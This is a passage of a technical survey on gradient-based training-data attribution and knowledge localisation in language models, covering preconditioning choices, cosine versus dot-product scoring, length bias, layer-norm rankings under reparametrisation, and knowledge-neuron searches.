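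*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) presents TrackStar, a method that divides both gradients by the square root of the optimiser's estimate, so their product is divided twice. If two parameters' gradient entries are usually 10 and 1 in size, dividing once weights the parameters by 0.1 and 1, and dividing twice weights them by 0.01 and 1. Chang and colleagues justify the correction on the grounds that it approximates the curvature and that it follows the training process more faithfully, but the second reason supports dividing only once.

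Xia and colleagues also replace the dot product with a cosine, which distorts the scores of candidates with short gradients. With Adam's usual settings, nine-tenths of the weight in $m$, the running average of gradients, belongs to earlier examples. This part is the same for every candidate, so in a dot product it adds about the same amount to every score and hardly affects the order. But if a candidate's gradient is short, its $m$ has almost the same direction as the earlier examples' average, so its cosine score has little to do with its own content.

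The measured benefit of following Adam is small. Xia and colleagues used each type of gradient to select 5 per cent of a training set, then fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on the selection. The average score on three benchmarks was 50.5 with Adam's update, 49.7 with raw gradients and 46.0 with a random selection. Individual benchmark scores in their main experiment had standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.7 between runs, so a gap of 0.8 is weak evidence that Adam's update selects better examples. *GIST*, a 2026 paper on the same task, questions following Adam when training with LoRA, because Adam's rescaling treats parameters as independent. LoRA multiplies two small matrices, so the effect of changing an entry in one depends on the entries in the other.

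### Following the curvature

The influence function estimates the effect of removing an example by using the inverse Hessian, $H^{-1}$, to define the inner product between gradients. With the exact Hessian, the score would not depend on units. Rewriting the model as above divides the first entry of both gradients by 10 and the first parameter's curvature by 100, and these changes cancel in the score.

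Practical versions lose this property. $H$ may have no usable inverse, so researchers usually add a constant to each of its diagonal entries, a step called damping. With curvatures of 10 and 0.1, the undamped weights are 0.1 and 10. Adding 1 to both curvatures changes the weights to 0.09 and 0.91, and adding a very large constant restores the ranking given by the plain dot product. Sindlinger and colleagues note that such fixes make the score a worse estimate of the effect of removing a training example.

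To approximate $H$, TrackStar averages products of gradients computed for the actual training text, whereas K-FAC uses gradients for answers drawn from the model's own predictions. Suppose a one-layer model predicts the right one of two answers with a probability of 0.99. TrackStar gives the example a curvature weight of $(1-p)^2 = 0.0001$, while K-FAC gives it $p(1-p) = 0.0099$, which is the true value for such a model. In this example, TrackStar underestimates the curvature by a factor of 99 in directions the model has learned with confidence, and inverting the approximation inflates those directions by the same factor.

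Yet K-FAC is not always the better choice. Sindlinger and colleagues compared cosines computed without a preconditioner, with TrackStar's and with K-FAC's. For each of four grammatical phenomena, K-FAC was best at finding sentences that contained it, but TrackStar was best for facts. Using no preconditioner was worst throughout.

TrackStar's advantage on facts may come from a feature unrelated to the curvature of the training loss. Chang and colleagues noticed that the top results often imitated the template of the queries. They therefore mixed in a second matrix, computed from the queries' own gradients:

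$$R = \alpha R_{\text{query}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{train}}$$

The inverse of $R$ reduces the weight of any direction that is strong in all the queries. If the first parameter in our toy model responded mainly to the template, the inverse could produce weights like 0.01 and 1. Chang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.90 for encyclopaedia sentences and 0.99 for web pages, to suppress roughly the 1,000 strongest of 65,000 gradient components. Web pages needed the higher value because they are longer and have larger gradients.

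There is good evidence that the format of answers can dominate the cosine between gradients. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from five benchmarks into seven answer formats. After a correction for noise, the gradients of different benchmarks had a cosine near 0.4 if their answers had the same type of format, such as true or false. Gradients of the same benchmark in two different types of format had a cosine near zero. A researcher tracing facts will want to suppress the format, but it was as much a part of the training signal as the facts were.

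### One cosine or one per block

We can normalise the whole gradient at once, as TrackStar does, or normalise each block of parameters separately and add up the cosines, as Akyürek and colleagues did. A cosine over the whole gradient is a weighted sum of the blocks' cosines:

$$\cos(q,z) = \sum_b \frac{\lVert q_b \rVert\, \lVert z_b \rVert}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert z \rVert}\, \cos(q_b, z_b)$$

Here $q_b$ and $z_b$ are the parts of the two gradients that belong to block $b$. Blocks with long gradients get most of the weight. Summing the blocks' separate cosines gives every block a weight of 1, regardless of how much training changed it.

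Suppose the query's gradient is (10, 0) in one block and (1, 0) in another. Document C's gradients in those blocks are (8, 6) and (−1, 0), and document D's are (6, 8) and (1, 0). The cosine over the whole gradient is 0.78 for C and 0.60 for D, so C ranks first. If the cosine is calculated separately for each block and the two are added, C gets −0.2 and D gets 1.6, so D ranks first. The rankings differ because the second block has less than 1 per cent of the weight in the whole-gradient cosine but half of it in the sum.

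With equal weights, the score also depends on how the researcher divides up the model. Splitting a large matrix into two blocks doubles the matrix's maximum contribution to the score. The 2022 ablation removed normalisation altogether, so it doesn't show whether one cosine over the whole gradient would have worked as well.

Preconditioning can also even out the blocks. If TrackStar used only $R_{\text{train}}$, each block's average share of the squared length would be proportional to the number of gradient components kept for it. A document could still have an unusually strong gradient in one block, and that block would count for more in its score. Block-wise normalisation removes this information too.

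### Where length enters

A document's loss can be the sum or the average of its tokens' losses. Suppose a text of 4 tokens and a text of 100 tokens each contain one token whose gradient is identical to the query's. The other tokens' gradients have the same length and are perpendicular to the query's and to one another.

| Score | 4 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product, summed loss | 1 | 1 |
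| Dot product, averaged loss | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Cosine, either loss | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Averaging favours the short text by a factor of 25, just as it favoured the short distractors in CATT. The cosine reduces this factor to 5 but still favours the short text, because the other material in the long text increases the norm of its gradient. This is probably why very short sentences ranked so highly for Sindlinger and colleagues, who attribute this to unit normalisation.

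The tie under the summed loss wouldn't last in a real corpus, because chance matches add noise. If each unrelated token adds or subtracts 0.05 at random, the typical total is 0.1 for 4 tokens, 0.5 for 100 and 2.3 for 2,048, the maximum length of the web passages that Chang and colleagues searched. Among millions of long passages, many will by chance total more than the 1 that a relevant token adds. Chang and colleagues sum the loss, and without normalisation they often retrieved long, irrelevant texts.

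Xia and colleagues average the loss, and found the opposite bias. They measured shorter gradients for longer answers, and dot products selected very short training examples. The table gives the average length of the selected examples, with the benchmark score after fine-tuning in brackets:

| Target benchmark | Random | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 105.4 (46.5) | 11.3 (47.3) | 15.1 (50.2) |
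| TydiQA (answers from a passage) | 105.4 (52.7) | 19.7 (52.3) | 44.4 (56.2) |
| BBH (worked reasoning) | 105.4 (38.9) | 19.0 (37.4) | 101.2 (41.5) |

The dot product did worse than random selection on two of the three benchmarks. The cosine improved every score and chose longer examples, though they were still shorter than randomly chosen ones. This fits the toy calculation, but the targets' formats may explain part of it. In the selections that the LESS team released, Kim and colleagues found that single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the MMLU selection as in the full pool, and worked reasoning was 2.4 times as common in the BBH selection. A method that matches formats would choose short examples for MMLU and long ones for BBH even if it had no length bias.

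Xia and colleagues introduced the cosine in LESS because short answers were dominating the ranking. Kim and colleagues give the opposite reason, that it stops long answers from dominating. Long answers would dominate if LESS summed the loss over tokens instead of averaging it.

A cosine can sometimes rise with length. If a long text keeps repeating something slightly relevant, the matching parts of the gradient add up faster than the unrelated parts. For example, when TrackStar was given the query "Présent is in the following language", which the model had wrongly answered with "English", one of the top three passages it returned repeated over and over that an entry was "only available in English".

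Princeton's *Using LESS Data to Tune Models* (2024) describes the length problem as a reason to select individual tokens rather than whole sequences. The LESS team used the cosine instead because computing a gradient for every token would have taken too much compute.

### What the training run can justify

If the question is how much a step on an example lowered the query's loss, the training run settles most of these choices. The optimiser determines how to rescale the training gradient, and the training code how to combine the tokens. Some programs average the loss over all the tokens in a batch, so each document contributes the sum of its tokens' gradients. Others average within each example first, which gives short answers more influence per token. A score that removes this difference is less accurate.

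The way models are trained does not justify comparing gradients by cosine, because ordinary optimisers don't give every example a step of the same length. Many runs clip gradients, shortening any update that exceeds a set limit, but they usually clip the whole batch's gradient, which preserves the proportions between its examples. For estimating the effect of removing an example, the theory justifies the inverse Hessian but no particular amount of damping. The boundaries between blocks and TrackStar's $\alpha$ are design choices that researchers can only judge by their results.

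A benchmark can be a good reason to use normalisation in a search tool. Normalisation may also make the estimates of influence more accurate by reducing noise, since Chang and colleagues found that it helped them pick examples that raised the answer's probability in a further training step. But a benchmark that only gives credit for finding sentences that state the fact can't show that the estimates are more accurate. If B states the fact and A doesn't, the cosine ranks B above A, which is correct by the benchmark's standard, even though a plain gradient descent step on A would have lowered the query's loss four times as much as a step on B.

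## How the norm changes the ranking of layers and parameters

Researchers who compare layers also have to choose a norm. A layer's gradient can have millions of entries, and researchers must reduce them to one number before they can say which layer's gradient is largest. Their choice of norm can therefore affect where they think a fact is stored, for example if they infer that the model stores Curie's birthplace in the ninth layer because the gradient for "Warsaw" is largest there.

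### Four ways to measure a layer

Suppose layer A has four parameters and the gradient (3, 0, 0, 0), while layer B has sixteen parameters, each with a gradient of 1.

| Norm | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| L1 (sum of absolute values) | 3 | 16 |
| L2 (ordinary length) | 3 | 4 |
| Maximum absolute value | 3 | 1 |
| Root mean square | 1.5 | 1 |

Layer B ranks higher by the L1 and L2 norms, and layer A by the maximum and the root mean square. To first order, the L1 norm, the L2 norm and the maximum each give the largest possible change in the loss under a different limit on how far the layer's parameters may move. For the L1 norm, every parameter may move by one small unit. For the L2 norm, the parameters together may move a Euclidean distance of one unit. For the maximum, the absolute changes to all the parameters may add up to one unit, and the loss changes most if the whole unit goes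 to the most sensitive parameter. The root mean square is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of parameters, so it describes a typical parameter and not the layer as a whole.

An optimiser that moves every parameter by about the same amount, as Adam does in its first steps, can therefore change the answer more through B. An engineer who may edit only one parameter should choose A. The ranking also depends on how we divide the parameters into layers. If we split B into four blocks of four parameters, each block has an L2 norm of 2 and ranks below A.

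### The same function with different gradients

Agreeing on a norm doesn't settle the ranking. Take a model with two layers of one parameter each, which computes $y = abx$. The input is $x = 1$, the target is 5 and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(y-5)^2$, so the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (y-5)\,b, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = (y-5)\,a$$

At $(a, b) = (1, 4)$ the gradients are −4 and −1, so the first layer seems four times as important as the second. At $(4, 1)$ they are −1 and −4, so the second layer seems more important, even though both versions compute $y = 4x$. All four norms give the same result here because each layer has a single parameter.

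Attention heads in a transformer can be rescaled in the same way. A head computes its match scores from the product of a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix $W_K$. If we multiply $W_Q$ by $c$ and divide $W_K$ by $c$, the scores don't change, but the gradient of $W_Q$ is divided by $c$ and the gradient of $W_K$ is multiplied by $c$. The same holds for the value and output matrices, which carry information from the matched tokens.

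Measuring each pair as one unit doesn't help. In the toy model, the L2 norm of both gradients together is 4.1 at (1, 4), 2.8 at (2, 2) and 40 at (0.1, 40). In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) proves that choosing a suitable $c$ for each head can put a model's heads in any order, provided no gradient involved is zero. Kim also reversed the ranking of all 12 heads in one layer of a trained classifier without changing any predictions.

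Kim rescaled the heads of several text classifiers and ranked them by the L2 norm of their gradients before and after. In the median of 66 tests, only one of a layer's top three heads stayed in the top three. He then used such rankings to remove the 22 heads with the smallest gradients from a model that classifies the sentiment of sentences. The rankings from the original and rescaled versions disagreed about only four of the 22, but after pruning, the original had an accuracy of 50.92 per cent, close to chance, and the rescaled version had 94.84 per cent. The rescaled version did better by luck, since the rescaling carried no information about what the heads do.

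These distortions were deliberate, and most were large. The average gradient norm changed by a factor of between 2.0 and 3.5, whereas Kim could balance the paired matrices of eight public models with factors between 0.837 and 1.077. When one classifier was mildly rescaled, an average of 79 per cent of its top three heads kept their place. The gradient ranking of an untouched model is therefore less arbitrary than the theorem allows, but some compression methods routinely rescale paired matrices, and a ranking computed afterwards depends on that rescaling.

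A raw gradient norm measures how sensitive the loss is to the parameters as this version of the model stores them. That sensitivity matters for training because ordinary optimisers also depend on the parametrisation, as *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) argues. But when the model knows a fact equally well at (1, 4) and (4, 1), the larger gradient moving from the first layer to the second doesn't mean that the fact has moved too.

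### Multiplying the weight by the gradient

An obvious fix is to multiply each parameter by its gradient, so that the units cancel. In the toy model, this score no longer depends on the parametrisation, but it is the same for both layers. The product is $1 \times (-4) = -4$ for $a$ and $4 \times (-1) = -4$ for $b$, and both products are still −4 at (4, 1).

Apart from its sign, this product is the first-order estimate of how deleting the parameter would change the loss. The estimated increase is 4 for either parameter. The true increase is 12 for either one, because deleting it reduces the output to zero. The tie is therefore correct about the effect of deletion, but it doesn't show which layer "has" the knowledge.

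The tie follows from the freedom to rescale. Since $L(ca, b/c)$ is the same for every $c$, its derivative with respect to $c$ is zero, and at $c = 1$ this means

$$a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - b\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = 0$$

*Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) proves the general rule that the gradient is perpendicular to every direction in which such a symmetry moves the parameters.

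Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, extend the tie to networks with many neurons. They require a homogeneous activation function, such as ReLU, which passes positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a neuron has the total input $z$ and the output $\phi(z)$, with incoming weights $w$ (including its bias, a constant added to the input) and outgoing weights $v$. Then

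$$\sum_{\text{in}} w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = z\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \phi(z)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi(z)} = \sum_{\text{out}} v\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}$$

The middle step holds because $\phi(z) = z\,\phi'(z)$ for a homogeneous function. If there are no biases, the same argument applies at each layer, so every layer's total equals the output times the gradient with respect to the output. In the toy model, this total is $4 \times (-1) = -4$. With biases, the totals differ only by the biases' contributions.

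A layer's total therefore contains no information about that layer, and its average depends only on its size. If two layers each total −4, and one has 100 parameters and the other 10,000, their averages are −0.04 and −0.0004. Tanaka and colleagues used this to explain why some pruning methods delete a network's largest layer entirely, which leaves the network untrainable.

Taking absolute values breaks the exact tie between layers. Two layers with the scores (3, −7) and (−1, −3) both total −4, but their absolute values add up to 10 and 4. The first layer now ranks higher because its scores have opposite signs, which partly cancel in the signed total. Tanaka and colleagues found that a pruning score based on absolute values still averaged lower in larger layers, much as the exact law predicts.

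Kim instead multiplies the norm of a matrix by the norm of its gradient. This score picked the same top three heads before and after rescaling in all 66 tests, and it doesn't force paired matrices to have equal scores. However, it only works if one factor rescales the whole matrix. Suppose the weights are (1, 1) and the gradient is (1, 1), which gives a score of 2. If we store the first weight as a number ten times as large, the weights become (10, 1), the gradient becomes (0.1, 1) and the score rises to about 10.1.

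### The influence of the starting point

The tie matters even if we ignore a model's alternative versions and consider only its actual parameters, because it also explains how the model came to have those parameters. Under plain gradient descent with very small steps, $a^2$ changes at the rate $-2a\,\partial L/\partial a$ and $b^2$ at the rate $-2b\,\partial L/\partial b$. These rates are equal, so $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant throughout training.

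When the toy model's weights start at (1, 4), they end near (1.23, 4.06). When they start at (4, 1), they end near (4.06, 1.23). The model learns $y = 5x$ in both cases, but the layer that started with the smaller weight has a gradient more than three times as large as the other's throughout training, so the initial values determine which layer has the larger gradient.

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, derive conservation laws of this kind for attention layers. Larger steps weaken these laws, as does weight decay, which shrinks all parameters a little at each step. This may be why the public models that Kim examined are close to balance.

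### Weights whose scale doesn't matter

Batch normalisation rescales a neuron's input to a standard size, so multiplying all the neuron's incoming weights $w$ by a positive constant $c$ doesn't change the loss $L$. Differentiating $L(cw)$ at $c = 1$ therefore gives $w \cdot \nabla L(w) = 0$, which means the products of weight and gradient add up to zero across the neuron's incoming weights. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) has the same result with biases included.

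For example, a neuron's weights (3, 4) might have the gradient (4, −3), so the products of weight and gradient are 12 and −12. If we double the weights, the gradient halves to (2, −1.5), although the function is unchanged. The gradient norm again depends on an arbitrary scale, and the summed product is zero for important and unimportant neurons alike. Zero can be a badly wrong estimate of the effect of deleting a neuron's weights, because shrinking them slightly has no effect, but deleting them removes everything the neuron computes from its inputs.

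### How much of this holds in a transformer

The totals are exactly equal for some pairs of matrices. Within a head, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have the same total if we count their biases, so the summed product can't show which of them holds a fact. The value and output matrices match in the same way. In the feed-forward part of a layer, the law for single neurons holds with ReLU. Many newer models use SwiGLU, which multiplies two streams of numbers. Kim shows that in these models we can still rescale the matrix that produces one stream (the "up" projection) against the matrix that multiplies the result, while the other stream stays fixed.

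The law that every layer has the same total does not hold for transformers. It requires all information from the input to pass through each layer, but a transformer's residual connections carry a copy past every layer. The softmax also isn't homogeneous. The totals of the sixth and ninth layers can therefore differ, so ranking layers by their totals is not meaningless by construction. The ranking orders layers by the estimated effect of deleting them, and these estimates have all the problems of using a slope to predict a large change.

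The zero sum applies even less directly here, because LayerNorm, the transformer's usual normalisation, acts on the sum of many layers' outputs. Doubling one layer's output weights changes that layer's share of the sum, so the model's answers change. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) accordingly treats LayerNorm as reducing the symmetries of an idealised transformer, and Kim left such approximate symmetries out of his tests. A single matrix's total would be near zero only if a normalisation step came directly after it, for instance in a model that normalises its queries.

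### What a Fisher metric makes invariant

We can also remove the dependence on parametrisation by changing the inner product. The Fisher matrix averages products of gradients over a collection of texts $x$, with answers $y$ drawn from the model's own predictions:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\; \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\top}\right]$$

The squared norm of a layer's gradient $g$ is then $g^{\top} F^{-1} g$, where $F$ is the layer's block of the matrix. As with the exact Hessian, rescaling a parameter does not change this norm. Neither does a smooth, reversible change of parametrisation that mixes the parameters within a layer.

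In the toy model, let $y$ be the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. The Fisher entries are then $b^2$ and $a^2$, which are 16 and 1 at (1, 4). The squared gradients are also 16 and 1, so the layers tie again, each with a score of 1. The same happens at (4, 1). In larger models, the scores can differ between layers.

This norm measures how much a layer could lower the query's loss for a given small change in the model's predictions across the whole collection. It would give little weight to a last-layer parameter that favours "Warsaw" in every context, because changing that parameter disturbs many other predictions. This is arguably closer to what people mean by where a particular fact is stored. However, the result depends on the collection of texts, and layer size still affects it. For answers drawn from the model's own predictions, the average of $g^{\top} F^{-1} g$ equals the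 number of parameters in the layer, so a layer four times as large scores four times as high on average.

Like the Hessian, the Fisher matrix is enormous, with 16 trillion entries for a layer of 1,000 by 4,000 weights. It also has no inverse if different parameters can compensate for one another. Damping makes it invertible, but the scores then depend on the parameters' units again. With a damping constant of 1, the scores in the toy model are $16/17 = 0.94$ and $1/2 = 0.5$ at (1, 4), and they swap at (4, 1).

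Keeping only the diagonal of $F$ takes much less computation, but it protects only against rescaling each parameter separately. A head's query and key matrices can often change in other ways without affecting its output. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes how any invertible matrix can mix the columns of one while its inverse cancels the effect in the other. Rotary position encoding, common in recent models, restricts these changes but still allows simple rescaling.

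Kim proposes scoring such pairs by the gradient with respect to the product of the two matrices. This score takes less computation and stays the same under any mixing. In the toy model, the derivative with respect to the product $ab$ is −1 at both (1, 4) and (4, 1). The pair gets only one score, so it cannot be used to rank one matrix above the other.

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) makes the more general point that any metric, even the plain L2 norm, gives invariant results if we transform it along with the parameters. For example, we could convert every other version back to (1, 4) before measuring lengths. The ranking would then be stable, but it would still depend on our arbitrary choice of (1, 4).

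### Which layers are best for tracing training data

Researchers doing data attribution also often have to choose which layers to use, because computing influence from every layer takes a lot of compute. The 2022 layer sweep favoured the embedding layer. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* had argued for the same choice on the ground that gradients in later layers largely cancel out. If one training example pushes a weight by +10 and another by −10, the weight doesn't move, yet both examples get large influence scores from it.

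To measure this, Yeh and colleagues divide the summed gradient norms of all training examples by the distance the weights actually moved:

$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_c \sum_i \eta_c \,\lVert \nabla_W L(z_i) \rVert}{\sum_c \lVert W_{c+1} - W_c \rVert}$$

Here $c$ runs over the checkpoints and $i$ over the training examples. In a small network that sorts news articles, the ratio was 16,789 for the 102 biases and 2,555 for the other weights. Leaving the biases out of TracIn improved its choice of examples. When Yeh and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring examples and retrained, the prediction for the right class fell by an average of 0.065 if the score excluded the biases and 0.036 if it included them.

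They then compared this network's layers, without biases. Deleting an article's proponents should lower the prediction, and deleting its opponents should raise it.

| Layer used for TracIn | Cancellation ratio | Change after deleting proponents | Change after deleting opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (embedding) | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
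| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

The early layers have less cancellation and better results, but comparing four layers of one network can't establish that cancellation is the cause, since early layers differ from late ones in many other ways. For example, gradients of different articles were less alike in the first layer (average cosine of 0.035) than in the last (0.23), which could by itself make examples easier to tell apart.

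For larger transformer classifiers, Yeh and colleagues compared only the embedding layer and the last layer. Deleting proponents chosen with the embedding layer lowered the prediction by 0.100 for toxic comments and 0.166 for news, compared with 0.013 and 0.021 for the last layer. A score that combined word overlap with the loss gradient also beat the last layer on both tasks, so shared words explain part of the advantage. The embedding layer still had a smaller lead (0.018 against 0.006) when the candidates were the comments with the least word overlap. That lead disappeared without the start and end markers and other common tokens, whose gradients reflect the context. Yeh and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for models that generate text.

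Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested the explanation on four models with up to seven billion parameters. They mislabelled some training examples for eight language tasks, removed the 30 per cent with the lowest influence scores, and retrained. The correlation between a layer's cancellation ratio and the resulting accuracy was weak, between −0.4 and 0.3 depending on the model and method. They also found complete cancellation in individual embedding weights, even though the ratio for the layer as a whole was low.

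No layer was best in every model. Early and middle attention layers did best in Mistral 7B and Qwen-2.5. In RoBERTa-Large, TracIn worked best on the embedding layer, but DataInf, an influence function with a simplified curvature term, did even better on the last six attention layers. In Llama-3.2, no choice of layer beat removing examples at random. These results come from filtering out mislabelled data, which is a different task from finding the source of one fact, so they don't refute the 2022 sweep. They do weaken the case for using cancellation as a general rule for choosing layers.

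How the scores were combined mattered as much as the layer. When Vitel and Chhabra averaged TracIn scores over the validation examples, Mistral's classification head, its last layer, ranked twelfth among the configurations. When they instead used voting, with each validation example's votes going to the training examples that scored lowest for it, a few huge scores could not dominate, and the same head tied for first.

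### Locating memorised paragraphs

*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) used layer-wise gradients to look directly for stored text in GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 12 layers. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of paragraphs from its training data and called a paragraph memorised if the model reproduced the next 50 exactly. This was true of 442 paragraphs. For 12,422 others, the model reproduced at most ten tokens before its first mistake.

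Each matrix was scored by the largest absolute value in its gradient of the loss on the continuation. The gradients were smaller overall for memorised paragraphs, as the factor $1-p$ predicts, but a larger share of the gradient was in the lower layers. (One caption in the paper reverses this, apparently by mistake.) An appendix shows a similar pattern with sums of absolute values, so the result doesn't depend on using the maximum.

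This comparison is also safer than a plain ranking of layers. A rescaling that triples a matrix's gradient triples it for both groups of paragraphs, so the ratio between the groups stays the same. Layer size also cancels out of this ratio. The contrast is therefore good evidence that the model's sensitivity is distributed differently for memorised text.

The claim about one particular component is more vulnerable to rescaling. Stoehr and colleagues single out the value matrix of one head in layer 1, where the maximum gradient was especially large. Rescaling that matrix and compensating in the head's output matrix could change its place in the gradient ranking without changing the model's output. The head's attention weights are better evidence because this rescaling doesn't affect them. The head attends mostly to rare tokens, with a correlation of −0.97 between attention and token frequency.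 However, activation patching pointed to other components.

As a further check, Stoehr and colleagues tried to make the model forget memorised paragraphs by training only the 0.1 per cent of weights with the largest absolute gradients. Training these weights for ten steps with Adam erased more of the memorised text than training all the weights did, and damaged other paragraphs less. Training a random 0.1 per cent of the weights did not work.

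The failure of the random weights is unsurprising. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, so the expected change in the loss is proportional to the L1 norm of the gradient over the chosen weights, and choosing the weights with the largest gradient entries maximises it. The limited damage to other paragraphs is more informative, because nothing in the selection guaranteed it. The objective penalised changes to the model's behaviour on other paragraphs, but that penalty is at its minimum at the original parameters, so its gradient there is zero. If the weights were selected at those parameters, as the description suggests, the selection depended only on the memorised text.

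Other methods point to different layers. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) contrasts the lower-layer gradients with an experiment by Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal, who reduced verbatim recall by switching off attention in the highest layers. It explains the difference by saying that different forms of memorisation rely on different attention blocks. The two methods could also give different results for the same paragraph, because gradients measure sensitivity to small changes in the weights, while switching off attention measures the effect of removing whole components.

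## Whether the located neurons and layers store the fact

A gradient search always returns some layers or neurons, even if the model has no particular place for the fact. Before concluding that a model stores a fact in the neurons that a search has found, researchers can apply three tests:

- Erasure: removing the neurons makes the model lose the fact and little else.
- Editing: changing the neurons makes the model give a different answer.
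- Rewording: searching with another wording of the question leads to the same neurons.

The results can disagree, as they would for these three imaginary neurons:

| What the neuron does | Erasure | Editing | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours "Warsaw" in every context | Fails, because the model also gets the capital of Poland wrong | Passes | Passes |
| Supplies Curie's birthplace, but so does a second neuron | Fails, because the answer survives | Passes if the new value outweighs the second neuron | Passes if the search finds it |
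| Supplies Curie's birthplace only after the words "was born in" | Passes for that wording | Passes for that wording | Fails |

Only the second neuron holds something specific to Curie that works in every wording, yet removing it changes nothing.

The editing test is the easiest to pass, because an edit can override a fact without deleting it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes components that look up a fact from later ones that extract the answer from the result. Methods that measure effects on the output, including attribution patching, may identify the later components. The paper hypothesizes that an edit there leaves the original fact inside the model, where someone could extract it another way.

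### The search for knowledge neurons

The best-known gradient search for stored facts comes from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied BERT, an early 12-layer model that fills in blanks. Its feed-forward layers contain 36,864 neurons. Each neuron has a value vector, a fixed list of numbers that it adds to the layer's output in proportion to its activity. Dai and colleagues hypothesise that these layers store facts and that a few "knowledge neurons" express each one. Their search has four steps:

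1. Take several prompts that express the fact in different words, about nine on average.
2. For each prompt, score the neurons with integrated gradients, raising their activity from zero to its actual value in 20 steps and using the probability of the right answer as the output.
3. Keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score for that prompt.
4. Of these, keep the neurons that more than 70 per cent of the prompts have in common. Raise or lower this percentage by five points at a time until the facts of a given relation have between two and five neurons on average.

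The search found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. This average is weak evidence of how compactly BERT stores facts, because the last step guarantees a value between two and five. That step also makes the rewording test part of the search by discarding neurons that matter for only a few of the prompts. Dai and colleagues assume these neurons express something else, such as syntax. If BERT used different neurons for different wordings, this procedure would hide it.

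What the scores measure is also unclear. The published formula changes one neuron at a time, so each score should equal the effect of removing that neuron alone. Computing the scores this way would take about 6.6 million gradient computations for a fact with nine prompts, but the search took only 13.3 seconds. Dai and colleagues presumably scaled all the neurons in a layer together, which takes about 2,000 computations. In that case, a neuron's score is its share of the effect of removing all the neurons in its layer.

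To test erasure, Dai and colleagues set the activity of a fact's knowledge neurons to zero. The probability of the right answer fell by 29 per cent on average, compared with 1.5 per cent for a similar number of neurons chosen for high activity. Doubling the knowledge neurons' activity raised the probability by 31 per cent. The scores do identify neurons that affect the answer. But a 29 per cent fall would only reduce a probability of 0.9 to 0.64, so the right answer would still be the most likely.

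The neurons were fairly specific. Two facts with the same relation, such as two people's birthplaces, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. The neurons were also more active on web texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer (with the answer masked) than on texts chosen for the subject alone.

To test editing, Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's embedding from the located neurons' value vectors and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The model switched to the intended answer in 34.4 per cent of cases. Editing random neurons never produced this switch, but random neurons are a weak control, because a neuron that is inactive on the prompt adds nothing to the output, whatever its value vector contains. Active neurons with low scores would have been a fairer comparison.

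They also tried to erase whole relations by zeroing the value vectors of 20 neurons. For birthplaces, the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) rose from 1,450 to 2,996, while its perplexity on other relations rose by only 1.1 per cent. This is weak evidence of a clean removal, because BERT was already very poor at these questions. A perplexity of 1,450 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.0007 for the right answer. BERT did better on work locations, where erasure raised perplexity from 58 to 140 but also raised perplexity on other relations by 10 per cent.

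### Neurons for grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on English grammar. Their main example is agreement between a noun and "this", "that", "these" or "those". In BERT, the search found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural. It found the plural neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron for 93 per cent of the pairs with "this" and 75 per cent of the pairs with "that". By the measures that Dai and colleagues use, these grammatical patterns were about as localised as facts, and their neurons were in the same top layers.

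This alone is no objection to knowledge neurons, since a model could store facts and grammar in the same way. The effects of removing the plural neuron are more of a problem. Removing it made plural words less likely, including words the search had not used, such as "several". It also made "scattered" less likely, although that word often occurs with a plural but doesn't require one ("scattered rioting" is grammatical). Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect which words tend to occur together, and that this is not knowledge. The evidence from "scattered" concerns grammar, so it applies to facts only by analogy.

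Niu and colleagues also object that the neurons have too little control over the answer. Suppressing them reversed at most 5.2 per cent of BERT's choices between a right and a wrong form. For facts, they cite an earlier evaluation in which knowledge-neuron edits produced the intended answer in 1.66 to 47.86 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. The 34.4 per cent in the original experiment falls within this range. These figures are compatible with the neurons holding part of a fact, but not with these few neurons determining the answer.

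### Different wordings, different neurons

In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) examined the assumption behind the last step of the search. They found the neurons for each wording of a fact separately and calculated a consistency score, the number of neurons found for more than one wording divided by the number found for at least one. If three wordings lead to the neurons {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4} and {5}, only neuron 3 recurs, so the score is 1/5.

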